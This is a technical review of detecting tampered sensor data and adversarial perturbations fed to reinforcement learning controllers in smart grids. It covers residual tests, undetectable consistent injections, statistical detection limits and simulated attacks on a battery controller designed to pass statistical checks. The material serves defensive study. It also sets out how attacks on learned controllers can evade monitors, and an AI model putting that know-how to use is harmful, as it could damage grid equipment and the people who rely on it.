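# Detecting tampered inputs to reinforcement learning controllers in smart grids

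## The controller, its telemetry and where a detector sits

Operators of an electricity grid must keep its voltage and frequency close to fixed values, which they do by adjusting transformers, batteries, generators and switches. In a smart grid, much of this adjustment is automatic. Sensors send measurements of the network to a program, which computes a response for the equipment to carry out. Researchers have proposed using reinforcement learning (RL) for some of these tasks. RL is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to choose actions that maximize a numerical reward. Anyone who falsifies the data an RL controller receives can influence the equipment it controls. A detector is a monitor meant to catch the falsified data, or the unusual action that results, before the action takes effect.

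Researchers have seldom tested such a detector on an RL controller for a grid. Most of the evidence comes from grid monitoring without a learned controller, or from simulated robots and games, so the reported detection rates may not apply to RL grid controllers.

### A controller on a distribution feeder

A distribution feeder carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. Its voltage falls as customers draw current and rises where solar panels feed power back in. A controller might read the voltage at each bus (a connection point on the network), customer loads, solar output and the charge left in a few batteries. It would then set the batteries' charging or discharging power and the transformers' tap positions. Changing a tap position raises or lowers the voltage downstream in small steps. The vector of readings the controller receives at one time step is its *observation*, and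 the settings it sends are its *action*. The *reward* is a number that scores the result, and the *policy* is the learned rule, usually a neural network, that maps the observation to the action.

*PowerGym* (Fan, Lee and Wang, 2021) is an open-source simulation of almost exactly this problem. Its observation lists each bus voltage in per unit (as a fraction of its nominal value, normally between 0.8 and 1.2), whether each capacitor is on, each voltage regulator's tap (one of 33 positions), and each battery's charge and power. Load and solar output are not included, so they affect what the controller observes only through the voltages. The controller acts once an hour over a 24-hour day.

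The reward in PowerGym is minus the sum of three penalties. The first adds up how far each bus's voltage strays outside a band of 5% either side of nominal, so a bus at 1.07 times nominal contributes 0.02. The second is proportional to the share of power lost in the wires. The third penalizes moving taps, switching capacitors and discharging batteries, to limit wear on the equipment. In the published settings for the 13-bus feeder, moving a regulator by one tap adds a penalty of 1/33, or about 0.03, which is more than the penalty for leaving one bus at 1.07 for an hour. The controller can therefore accept a voltage violation to avoid a larger penalty elsewhere. *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) notes more generally that standard RL training does not represent line or voltage limits explicitly, so the controller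 avoids breaches only to the extent that they reduce its reward. Some newer designs keep the limits separate from the reward. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark with half-hour steps, the reward is minus the power loss, and a separate signal counts the buses outside the safe band.

An RL controller may perform no better than the conventional rule it would replace. Wang, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation*, trained one to regulate voltage with the batteries of parked electric vehicles on a simulated 34-bus feeder. In nominal scenarios it performed about as well as a droop controller, a fixed rule that changes power output in response to voltage. If the gap is that small elsewhere too, an operator who distrusts the data can switch to droop control as a fallback and lose little performance. A droop rule that responds only to the voltage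 at its own bus also depends on far fewer remote readings.

Researchers have tried reinforcement learning on several grid tasks, including voltage control. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) also lists frequency control, energy storage and demand response, in which customers (often buildings with flexible heating and cooling) shift their consumption. Chen and colleagues also cover topology control, which reroutes power by switching lines. Nearly all of this work takes place in simulation. An exception is *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026), which draws on a real deployment at a research factory. One difficulty it names is partial observability, meaning that the sensors do not report everything that determines what the system does next. This also makes tampering harder to detect, because an unmeasured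 cause and a falsified reading can look the same in the data.

### From sensor to command

On the example feeder, an instrument at the bus measures the voltage and a communication device sends the value to a control centre. Software there may run state estimation, which computes the most likely voltages and angles across the network from redundant, noisy measurements. The controller receives the result as part of its observation and issues a command, which a tap changer or battery inverter executes.

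Most of this telemetry travels through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), a system that polls grid devices in turn. The Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal utility, gives the polling interval as 2 to 4 seconds in its fact sheet *BPA leads the nation with its use of synchrophasor technology* (2016). Phasor measurement units (PMUs), which report the magnitude and phase angle of voltage and current against a common clock, send 30 to 120 samples a second. *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same figures, with SCADA at 1 to 5 seconds. PMUs are mostly on the high-voltage transmission grid, so a feeder controller will usually depend on slower data.

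A controller that acts once an hour uses only one of the 900 to 1,800 SCADA polls that arrive between its actions. A detector that reads every poll therefore has far more evidence than one that reads only the controller's observations, and it can raise an alarm within seconds. However, an attacker needs to falsify only the readings that enter the controller's next observation.

A PMU time-stamps each sample at the source, whereas the control centre time-stamps SCADA data on arrival. If an attacker resends an old SCADA reading, it therefore gets a new time stamp. To pass off an old PMU sample as current, the attacker would also have to alter its time stamp.

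Telemetry can mislead even when no one has tampered with it. The U.S. Department of Energy's *North American Synchrophasor Initiative NASPI Program Information* (2012) compares SCADA and PMU recordings of the same disturbance. Only two of the SCADA units registered any change, which looked like noise, and the lowest frequency in the SCADA data was 60.00 Hz. The PMUs recorded a dip to 59.91 Hz and about seven seconds of oscillation afterwards. PMU data can mislead too. Chatterjee and colleagues describe an event in Texas in October 2024 in which PMU data showed a 25 MW oscillation at about 7.5 Hz at a crypto-mining site, while a faster waveform recorder at the same location showed 50 MW at about 23 Hz. A detector that compared the two instruments would have found a large disagreement with no attacker present. Both events come from ordinary grid monitoring, without a learned controller.

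An attacker can alter data at the sensor itself, in transit between the sensor and the controller, or in the command on its way out to the equipment. Whichever reading the attacker changes, the physical grid does not change with it. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, with *s* for the true state and *δ* for the falsification, the controller computes its action from the altered observation:

*a*(*t*) = π(*s*(*t*) + *δ*(*t*))

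The grid then moves on from its true state, under that action and outside influences *v* such as weather and demand:

*s*(*t*+1) = *f*(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*), *v*(*t*))

Suppose the true voltage at a bus on the example feeder is 0.96 and the falsified reading is 1.06. A policy trained to correct high voltage will tend to lower the tap, and the true voltage may then fall below the lower limit of 0.95.

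The controller's action affects the next set of readings, some more predictably than others. In PowerGym's equations, the action alone determines the next tap position, and the action and the present charge determine the next battery charge. The next voltages depend on the action and on loads that vary at random. A monitor can therefore check a reported tap position or battery charge almost exactly, but it can check a voltage only to within the uncertainty about load, so attackers who know this will prefer to tamper with the voltages.

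### Attacks and attackers

*False data injection* means replacing or altering measurements so that the receiver works from a false picture of the grid. A well-known target is state estimation, which is usually protected by a test on the residuals, the differences between the measurements and the fitted model's values for them. An *adversarial perturbation* is false data injection aimed at a neural network. It is a small change to the observation, computed to make the network choose a bad action. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) defines it as a vector added to an RL controller's voltage readings, with a fixed bound on the size of every entry. The bound is meant to represent a stealthy attack, assuming that small changes pass the data checks.

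A *replay* sends genuine readings from an earlier time in place of current ones. Each reading is plausible on its own, and only its timing is wrong. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) include a similar fault in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark of detectors for RL systems, replacing each observation with one from up to ten steps earlier. They explain that a detector judging observations one at a time has nothing to flag, because every delayed state was once a normal state. They test on LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, but the reasoning also applies to a feeder.

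*Command tampering* changes the action after the controller has issued it and leaves the measurements alone. Mittag and colleagues also describe a counterpart to this attack, a stuck actuator, where the log holds the action the controller chose while the engine repeats a different one. Checking the observations for forgery finds nothing because they are all true, so a detector has to look for a mismatch between the command and its effect. Poisoning, which corrupts the training data before the controller goes into service, is a separate problem.

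The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attackers by what they know about the learning system. A *white-box* attacker has full knowledge of it, including its architecture and training data. A *black-box* attacker has little or no knowledge of it, and may only be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. *Gray-box* attackers fall in between. These labels describe only knowledge of the model, so a black-box attacker may still have access to the network. In Chen and colleagues' threat model, the black-box attacker has never seen the controller's parameters but can read its observations, query it and write to its inputs. On a real feeder, that access would already be a serious intrusion.

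An *adaptive* attacker knows the detector and shapes the attack to avoid it. NIST classifies adaptive attacks as a kind of white-box attack. When judging detectors, it helps to separate knowledge of the detector from knowledge of the controller, because an attacker may know the controller thoroughly without realizing that a detector is running, or may know a commercial detector well but little about the controller. A detection rate measured against an attacker who ignores the detector is little guide to how well it would catch one who has studied it.

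### The parts of a detector and its position

Every detector consists of a score, a threshold and a response. The score is a number, computed at each time step, that rises with the evidence of something abnormal. On the example feeder, it could be the gap between the reported voltage at a bus and the voltage a model predicted. A score above the threshold raises an alarm, and designers normally set the threshold using clean data. Most of the detectors that Mittag and colleagues test use a high percentile of the clean scores, while one uses the highest score on a held-out set of clean data. A threshold at the 99th percentile produces false alarms on about 1% of normal steps, as long as the grid keeps behaving as it did when the designers collected the data.

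The response to an alarm might be a message to an operator, a hold on the last safe setting, or a switch to a fallback controller. Each has drawbacks; for example, holding the taps still while solar output climbs can push the voltage over the limit. The acceptable rate of false alarms therefore depends on which response an alarm triggers.

A detector can sit in three places:

- **On the measurements.** The monitor examines readings before the controller uses them, by testing them against the physics of the network or against their own recent history. It needs no knowledge of the controller, and utilities could run it whether or not the controller is a learned one.
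- **Inside the controller.** The monitor uses signals from the policy itself, such as disagreement among several networks trained for the same task. The idea is that an observation unlike the training data will produce more disagreement. An attack that stays close to normal data may produce none.
- **On the proposed action.** The monitor checks the command before it goes out, for example by simulating its effect on the feeder and blocking it if a voltage would leave the band. The weak point is the starting state of that simulation: if it comes from the same falsified readings, the check approves actions for a grid that does not exist.

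A command altered after the last check escapes all three unless a monitor compares later measurements with the command the controller issued. *Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning based Topology-Agnostic Defense for Virtual Power Plants* (2026) proposes an active version of that comparison. A virtual power plant is a group of small generators and batteries that one operator runs as a unit. In the proposal, the operator makes small secret changes to some of the units' settings and tests whether the expected trace appears in the voltage measurements. These changes slightly disturb the grid.

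The RL in that proposal belongs to the defence, as it does in much of the literature on reinforcement learning and smart grid attacks. Some researchers train an RL agent to decide when to raise an alarm, and others train one to search for damaging attacks. The grid in such a study may run entirely under conventional control. Some RL controllers learn to limit the damage from an attack, treating it as another random disturbance, without using a detector. A high detection rate for an RL-trained detector does not show whether tampered inputs to an RL controller can be detected.

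### Detection rates, false alarms and delay

Suppose a detector on the example feeder scores 1,000 normal hours and 100 hours with falsified readings. The counts are invented for illustration.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked hours | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Normal hours | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The *detection rate* is the share of attacked cases that raise an alarm, here 90%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of normal cases that raise one, here 2%, or about one false alarm every two days on a controller that acts hourly. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so neither is very informative without the other.

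AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector gives a random attacked case a higher score than a random normal one. The table's hours form 100,000 such pairs, so if the attacked hour has the higher score in 96,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.96. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Because AUROC averages over every threshold, including many that no utility would tolerate, a detector with a good AUROC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false-alarm rates a control room needs.

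FPR95 is the point on the curve that gives the false-alarm rate when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of anomalous cases. If catching 95 of the 100 attacked hours means flagging 120 of the 1,000 normal ones, the FPR95 is 12%. Mittag and colleagues use this version. Work on image recognition often uses the reverse, in which normal data counts as the positive class. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) defines FPR95 as the share of anomalies that pass as normal when the detector accepts 95% of normal data, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) uses the same definition. On the feeder, accepting 95% of normal hours allows 50 false alarms. If 92 attacked hours then raise an alarm, the detector misses 8 and the reversed FPR95 is 8%. Because the same detector can score 12% or 8% on the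 same data, figures from the two conventions should not be listed in the same column.

Whether we count hours or attacks matters as much. If an attack lasts ten hours and the detector raises an alarm in one of them, the detection rate is 10% by hours and 100% by attacks. Time of day can also distort the comparison. A score that rises every afternoon with the load will seem to detect any attack that begins at noon. Mittag and colleagues guard against this kind of drift by comparing each attacked step with a clean step from the same point in the run.

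*Detection delay* is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm. Researchers often report it in steps, but step lengths vary widely. Ten SCADA polls take 20 to 40 seconds, while ten steps of an hourly controller take ten hours. If a detector never raises an alarm, researchers conventionally count the delay to the end of the episode. Mittag and colleagues follow that rule, and *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly assigns a miss the full length of the episode. The mean delay then depends on both how quickly the detector catches attacks and how many it misses. For example, if a detector catches eight of ten attacks after one hour each and misses two that began 18 hours before the episode ended, its mean delay is 4.4 hours.

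## What measurement checks can and cannot detect in theory

Most transmission grids have more meters than a control centre needs to work out the voltages, so the surplus readings can be used to check the rest. If one meter reports a false value, that value will usually disagree with what the other readings imply. State estimation, the calculation that works out the voltages, relies on this redundancy and also provides the standard test for bad data. Utilities developed that test for grid monitoring, not for learned controllers.

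### The residual test

In the simplest version, the *DC model*, engineers replace the power-flow equations with linear ones in which the unknowns are voltage angles. The *m* meter readings *z* then depend on the *n* unknowns *x* through a matrix *H*, which follows from the network's layout and line parameters, plus meter noise *e*:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

The estimator looks for the *x* that minimizes the weighted sum of squared errors

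*J* = Σ (*z*ᵢ − *H*ᵢ*x*)² / σᵢ²

where *H*ᵢ is the row of *H* for meter *i* and σᵢ is the standard deviation of that meter's noise. Accurate meters therefore count for more. Writing *R* for the diagonal matrix of the noise variances, the solution is

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*z*

The residual *r* = *z* − *Hx̂* is the difference between the readings and the values computed from the best-fitting state. If the noise is Gaussian and no reading is bad, the minimum value of *J* follows a chi-square distribution with *m* − *n* degrees of freedom, so its mean is *m* − *n*. The operator chooses a false-alarm rate and takes the threshold from that distribution.

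A small example has two unknown angles and three sensors. Sensor 1 reads the first angle, sensor 2 reads the second, and sensor 3 reads the power flowing between the two points, which in the DC model is proportional to the difference between the angles. With units that make the proportion 1,

*H* = [[1, 0], [0, 1], [1, −1]]

All three sensors have noise with standard deviation σ = 0.01. Least squares gives *x̂*₁ = (2*z*₁ + *z*₂ + *z*₃)/3 and *x̂*₂ = (*z*₁ + 2*z*₂ − *z*₃)/3. Each residual has magnitude |*d*|/3, where *d* = *z*₁ − *z*₂ − *z*₃ is the discrepancy, so the test statistic is *J* = *d*²/(3σ²). The test therefore checks only whether sensor 3 agrees with the difference between the other two. There is one surplus reading, so *J* has one degree of freedom, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is 6.63. The alarm goes off when |*d*| exceeds about 0.045.

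### Injections that leave the residual unchanged

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows *H* can change the readings without changing the residual at all. The residual is a linear function of the readings, *r* = *Sz*, with

*S* = *I* − *H*(*H*ᵀ*R*⁻¹*H*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*R*⁻¹

Multiplying *S* by *H* gives *H* − *H* = 0. If the attacker adds a vector *a* = *Hc* to the readings, for any *c*, the residual is unchanged, since *S*(*z* + *Hc*) = *Sz*, but the estimated state moves by exactly *c*. The false readings are the ones untampered meters would have sent if the true state had been *x* + *c*. Lowering the threshold does not help, because *J* has the same value with and without the attack.

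The table applies this to the three-sensor example. The alarm rates assume Gaussian noise, a single set of readings and the threshold of 6.63.

| Added to sensors 1, 2 and 3 | Average addition to *J* | Shift in estimated *x*₁ | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| (0.02, 0, 0) | 1.33 | 0.013 | 8% |
| (0.05, 0, 0) | 8.33 | 0.033 | 62% |
| (0.02, 0, 0.02) | 0 | 0.020 | 1% |
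| (0.20, 0, 0.20) | 0 | 0.200 | 1% |

Noise can mask a small change that is inconsistent with the other readings, but averaging over time makes the change easier to detect. If the attacker keeps sensor 1 wrong by 0.02 and the monitor averages *d* over ten polls, the chance of an alarm rises from 8% to 86%, provided the noise is independent from poll to poll and the meters have no constant error of their own. A change that is consistent with the other readings adds nothing to *d*, so the check cannot detect it, whatever its size and however many polls the monitor averages.

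An attacker still needs access to the right sensors to make a consistent injection. To shift *x*₁ alone, the attacker has to alter sensors 1 and 3 together. If the utility secures sensor 3, the only consistent injections left raise or lower both angles by the same amount. If it secures any two of the three sensors, no consistent injection is possible. In general, *n* secured meters are enough to rule out consistent injections if those meters alone determine the state.

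The attacker also needs an up-to-date *H*, as does the utility. *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three buses joined by three identical lines, where the flows satisfy *P*₁₂ − *P*₁₃ + *P*₂₃ = 0. If the reactance of the first line halves, the relation becomes 0.5*P*₁₂ − *P*₁₃ + *P*₂₃ = 0. A test that still used the old relation would find a discrepancy of half the flow on that line, even without an attack.

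### The same limit under the full AC equations

Real power flows depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines of angle differences, so the readings are *z* = *h*(*x*) + *e* with a nonlinear function *h*, and a fixed matrix no longer describes which injections are consistent. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, treat the noise-free readings that some state could produce as a curved surface within the space of all possible readings. Apart from scaling by the noise, *J* is the squared distance from the actual readings to that surface. Any false readings close enough to the surface will pass, however the attacker produced them.

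An attacker who knows *h* exactly can keep the false data on the surface. Xiao and Weng study an attacker who does not know the line parameters but has past measurements and knows the general form of the AC equations, which is the same for every grid. They prove that a neural network with that form built in can produce false data that passes the residual test at a rate at least equal to the test's nominal pass rate for normal data. The proof assumes that the network reconstructs normal measurements exactly, which is an idealization because a network that compresses *m* readings into *n* numbers cannot reproduce independent noise on every meter. Xiao and Weng accept that finite data and modelling errors make larger attacks easier to detect in practice.

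Their simulations suggest that relying on the idealization makes the attack only slightly easier to detect. They used six standard test grids with 14 to 200 buses, 1,440 sets of readings for each, demand profiles from a utility in Pittsburgh, and 2% measurement noise, which they describe as typical of SCADA. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, they varied the size of the attack by a factor of 30. The test flagged 3.0% of the smallest attacks and 7.6% of the largest. At the intermediate size used for most experiments, it flagged 4.9%, no more than the 5% of normal data it was set to flag. A detector trained to recognize normal measurement patterns did slightly worse, flagging between 1.6% and 5.4%.

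Cutting the attacker's record of past measurements from 1,440 sets to 144 made the false data easier to detect on every grid. On the 14-bus grid, restricting the number of meters the attacker could alter also improved detection, sharply so once the number fell below a critical level. Limiting access to archived telemetry is therefore a defence in its own right, as is securing individual meters.

The residual test checks the measurements from one moment at a time. In Xiao and Weng's 14-bus example, the false data followed the normal daily pattern but shifted the estimated states by a roughly constant amount. A monitor that compared each reading with the previous one might detect the jump at the start of such an attack, unless the attacker phased in the false data slowly. Xiao and Weng did not test such a monitor.

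### Flaws in the attacker's data

Attackers who must learn the grid's behaviour from data will get some of it wrong, and a detector can look for the errors. In a June 2026 paper, Li, Xiao, Weng and colleagues tried this on attacks that change the estimated state a lot but the readings very little. In one of their simulations, the estimated states moved by more than 5% while the residual stayed around 0.00005.

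Their detector does not need *H*. It takes a window of recent readings, divides each set of readings by its overall magnitude, and subtracts the average. It then applies a singular value decomposition, which splits the data into perpendicular directions ordered by how much the readings vary along each. Changes in the grid's state normally move the readings along the leading directions, so the remaining directions should contain little except noise. The score for a set of readings is the size of its component in those remaining directions.

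The usual practice of rescaling each sensor's readings by their own spread distorts the physical relations between sensors. In the three-sensor example, multiplying all three readings by the same number preserves *z*₁ − *z*₂ − *z*₃ = 0, but multiplying each by a different number does not.

This is consistent with the result for *a* = *Hc*, because an injection of that form has no component outside the directions that *H* allows. Li and colleagues show that if the attacker estimates those directions from *t* noisy past samples, the inconsistent part of the attack is at most proportional to σ/√*t* times the size of the attack. An attacker with four times as many samples can therefore expect to halve the inconsistent part, and one who knows *H* exactly can remove it.

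Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated grids with 14, 30, 57 and 118 buses. On all four, the scores rose clearly during the attack, while Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, failed. Two detectors built on neural networks for time series did about as well on the smallest grid, but had difficulty locating the attack on the larger ones and raised false alarms after it had ended. The method worked with noise up to about 0.01 per unit, which Li and colleagues consider typical of PMUs. With noise of 0.08 or more, an attacker could shift the state by 5% undetected. With full AC equations, the attack remained visible but the scores were noisier.

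Missing meters also lowered the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct (1 is perfect). On the 14-bus grid, it fell by less than 0.2 with up to five meters missing, and averaged just under 0.71 with ten missing. These F1 results give little indication of how often the method would raise false alarms in ordinary operation. The method sets its threshold by dividing the scores it assigns within a window into a high group and a low group, so it will find a dividing line even when the window contains no attack.

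Another flaw appears when the attacker replaces the readings altogether with the output of a neural network. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, found that such readings can agree with each other too well. A network trained to minimize squared error learns to output the average of all the readings compatible with its input. Averaging removes the random noise that real meters add, so the residual is unusually small. On a simulated 118-bus grid, the median *J* was 355 for normal readings and between 8 and 16 for three different attacks.

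The standard test raises an alarm only when *J* is too high. Liu and colleagues added a lower threshold and set the two limits at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of *J* in normal data. On the 14-bus and 118-bus grids, this two-sided test caught 89% to 99% of attacked readings, with a false-alarm rate of about 4%. The standard test caught at most 5% at a similar false-alarm rate. General-purpose outlier detectors applied to the same residuals caught at most 6%, because they flag points far from the normal data and the residuals from attacked readings lie close to its centre.

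The result depends on the noise and the number of surplus readings. Liu and colleagues used 1% Gaussian noise in the main tests. When they repeated one attack on the 14-bus grid with heavy-tailed, uniform or correlated noise, detection fell to between 70% and 88%. That grid had 41 surplus readings, so *J* was normally around 40 and a value of 8 was unusually low. The three-sensor example has only one surplus reading, and *J* is below 0.1 about a quarter of the time when nothing is wrong. A lower threshold on *J* would therefore help little on a feeder with few spare meters.

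Liu and colleagues left out attackers who adapt to the new test. An attacker can also avoid the flaw by adding a consistent change to the genuine readings, as in the 2009 construction. This keeps the real meter noise and leaves *J* unchanged, so a two-sided test has nothing extra to detect. Xiao and Weng also add their false data to genuine readings. Other defences try to outdate the attacker's knowledge of the grid, for example by changing the measurement layout or adding probing signals.

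### When the receiver is a reinforcement learning controller

None of these four grid studies attacked an RL controller or placed a residual test in front of one, so the conclusions below are inferences from the algebra.

An RL controller may read telemetry directly from field devices, in which case no estimator has checked it. A residual test on the controller's observation alone may not help, because without surplus readings the residual is zero whatever the attacker sends. PowerGym's observation, for example, contains no loads or power flows, and almost any set of bus voltages is consistent with some pattern of load. The test needs data from meters that the controller does not use.

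A residual test could do better against an attack on the policy than against an attack on the estimator if there are enough surplus readings, because the calculation of an adversarial perturbation does not require the false readings to obey the grid equations. Suppose the attacker shifts each reading in the three-sensor example up or down by 0.02, choosing the combination that moves the policy's action most. Of the eight possible combinations, six each add 1.33 to *J* and trigger an alarm 8% of the time. The other two, (0.02, −0.02, −0.02) and its opposite, each add 12 and trigger an alarm 81% of the time.

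Tampering is easier to detect when there are more surplus readings. If the attacker shifts every reading by *k* times its noise, and the pattern of ups and downs is unrelated to the grid equations, the shifts add (*m* − *n*)*k*² to *J* on average. On a 14-bus grid with 41 surplus readings, shifts of twice the noise would add an average of 164. The threshold for 5% false alarms is 57, so detection would be almost certain. Shifts of half the noise would add only about 10 to a normal average of 41, and would usually go undetected. Whether such small shifts could do damage depends on how sensitive the policy is to them.

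An attacker who knows both the policy and the grid equations could limit the search to perturbations consistent with those equations. The residual test would not detect such an attack, but the attack may be weaker because there are *n* directions to choose from instead of *m*.

### The limit for sequences of observations

False data that is consistent at every moment can still be implausible over time, for instance if a battery's reported charge rises while the controller is discharging it. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) examines how well any statistical test could detect tampering if it used the whole sequence of observations and actions. The paper covers RL controllers in general and does not include a test on a grid.

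The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much the probability distribution of the sequences a controller experiences without an attack, ρ, differs from the distribution under attack, ρ′. It is the average over normal sequences of the logarithm of ρ/ρ′, and it is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The best possible test for telling them apart uses the same ratio. When the divergence is zero, the ratio is 1 for every sequence, so no test can do better than chance. A detector that raises false alarms on 3% of normal sequences would then flag only 3% of attacked ones.

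A small divergence also limits detection. The inequality that Franzmeyer and colleagues use implies that a detector with a 3% false alarm rate can catch at most about 6% of attacked sequences when the divergence is 0.01 (in natural logarithms), and at most about 17% when it is 0.1.

An attack can meet this condition and still do damage. In a one-step example from Franzmeyer and colleagues, a system starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the controller must choose the action that suits the state. An attacker who always reports the wrong state reduces the expected reward from 1 to 0. But the controller then sees A two thirds of the time, so the attack is easy to detect over many runs. A more careful attacker always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The controller then sees A one third of the time and B two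 thirds of the time, as it would without an attack. The expected reward is 1/6, so this attack does less damage than the first.

To test this on longer tasks, the researchers used four common benchmarks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum, and two simulated running robots. The controllers had a detector that was trained on normal runs, accumulated evidence over time, and had a false-alarm rate of 3%. It caught conventional adversarial attacks nearly 100% of the time, but rarely caught attacks trained to keep the divergence below a limit adjusted to the detector's sensitivity on each task. Ten volunteers who watched videos of the two simpler tasks also found the conventional attacks suspicious, but could not reliably tell the low-divergence attacks from normal runs. This sample is too small to show that people in general would miss them.

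The theoretical limit holds only under certain conditions, and some of them would be difficult to meet on a grid:

- **The attacker controls everything the detector reads.** The sequences have to match in all the data available to the test. If the attacker falsifies only the controller's observations, a detector that also reads other meters can still find a contradiction.
- **The attacker can imitate the system.** Every false observation has to respond correctly to the controller's last action. In the experiments, the attacker had access to the unattacked system's exact rules of motion. A grid attacker would need a good model of the feeder, including how the load varies, and would have to see the commands as the controller issued them.
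- **The system leaves room for a false story.** Franzmeyer and colleagues rely on randomness in the system, or on symmetries such as a pole that can fall either way. If the starting state and the response to each action are fully predictable, any false observation is out of place.
- **No other evidence arrives.** The controller in their model does not observe its reward during operation. A utility may learn the true condition of the feeder from customer complaints or a maintenance crew.

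A grid detector can do better than the theoretical limit if it has data that the attacker cannot alter, such as readings from a voltage recorder on a separate communications link. The improvement depends on what those data measure. A recorder at one bus would make it possible to detect a false voltage reading there, but might provide little information about a bus on another branch of the feeder.

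## Attack experiments on simulated grid controllers

To stay hidden, an attacker has to keep false readings close to the true ones or consistent with the physics of the grid, and either restriction may limit the damage. Several research groups have attacked RL grid controllers in simulation, but most measured only the damage. In *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024) tested whether an attack on a battery controller could do significant harm and still leave data that a statistical test cannot tell from normal data.

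### A household battery in CityLearn

The controller ran in CityLearn, a simulator in which buildings shift their electricity use to suit the grid. It chose how fast to charge or discharge one house's battery every hour for a simulated year. Its observation had 31 features, including the outdoor temperature, sunlight, the electricity price, the house's load and the battery's charge, with forecasts for some of them. CityLearn takes its data from a Californian study of homes with solar panels, so the readings follow realistic daily and seasonal patterns. CityLearn does not model the wider grid, so the damage from an attack appears as extra electricity use in the house, and there are no network equations to base a residual test on.

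Broda-Milian and colleagues divided the house's consumption by what it would have used without an RL controller. With no attack, the ratio was 0.88, a saving of 12%. They then let a white-box attacker alter the controller's readings. The table shows the results for a controller that chose among 20 fixed levels of charging and discharging. Ramping measures how sharply demand changes from hour to hour, and all three columns are ratios of the same kind.

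| Aim of the attack | Consumption | Daily peaks | Ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.88 | 0.89 | 1.09 |
| Any wrong action (two methods) | 0.91–0.93 | 0.96–1.01 | 1.27–1.33 |
| The worst action every hour | 3.27 | 2.93 | 17.46 |

The attacks designed to cause any wrong action changed about 99% of the controller's decisions but added little to consumption, because the battery often charged only slightly faster or slower than it should have. The attack designed to cause the worst action more than tripled consumption but needed input changes about ten times as large. It moved the temperature readings by several degrees every hour, and Broda-Milian and colleagues judged it obvious from the data.

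The damage from a change of a given size also depends on the attacker's goal. Another test targeted a controller that could choose any charging rate, trained with the soft actor-critic (SAC) algorithm. The attacker tried to make the battery discharge when it should charge, and the reverse, and could change a reading by at most 0.05 on a scale where most features run from 0 to 1. Consumption rose to 1.24, compared with 1.02 for an attack of the same size without that goal. Random noise of up to 0.2 did no significant harm to the 20-level controller. A monitor that measured only how far the readings were from the truth would therefore score harmless noise higher than a damaging attack.

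### Testing whether attacked data look normal

To find an attack that might go unnoticed, the researchers lowered the limit to 0.03 for most features, left the clock and solar output readings unchanged, and ruled out impossible values such as negative sunlight. Ruling out impossible values cut the damage by more than a third.

They then compared the attacked observations with the originals using the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which measures how far apart two sets of samples are. It relies on a similarity function *k*. Broda-Milian and colleagues used a Gaussian one, which equals 1 for two identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. For sets *X* and *Y*,

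MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* and *x*′ are both from *X*, and *y* and *y*′ are both from *Y*. If the sets come from the same distribution, an observation is about as similar to members of the other set as to members of its own, and the result is close to zero. To see whether a value is larger than chance would produce, the test pools the two sets and redraws them at random many times, here 10,000. The *p*-value is the share of redraws in which the sets differ at least as much as the real ones did, so a low *p*-value is evidence that the distributions differ.

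The test also needs a baseline, because clean data can fail it. Winter observations do not follow the same distribution as summer ones, and comparing consecutive months, weeks or days often gave a large MMD too. Even a split into odd and even hours gave a *p*-value below 0.05. Broda-Milian and colleagues eventually split each day's hours at random, putting 12 in each half of the data. They repeated this 100 times to get a range of MMD values and *p*-values for clean data. An attack passed if its MMD was no higher than the clean range and its *p*-value was within the clean range.

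The restrained attack on the SAC controller passed, with an MMD below all 100 baseline values. The next table shows how much the restrained attack added to each measure for three controllers. The first two learned with proximal policy optimization (PPO), another common RL algorithm.

| Controller | Added consumption | Added daily peaks | Added ramping |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 20 levels | 0.025 | 0.060 | 0.142 |
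| PPO, any charging rate | 0.104 | 0.093 | 0.156 |
| SAC, any charging rate | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.123 |

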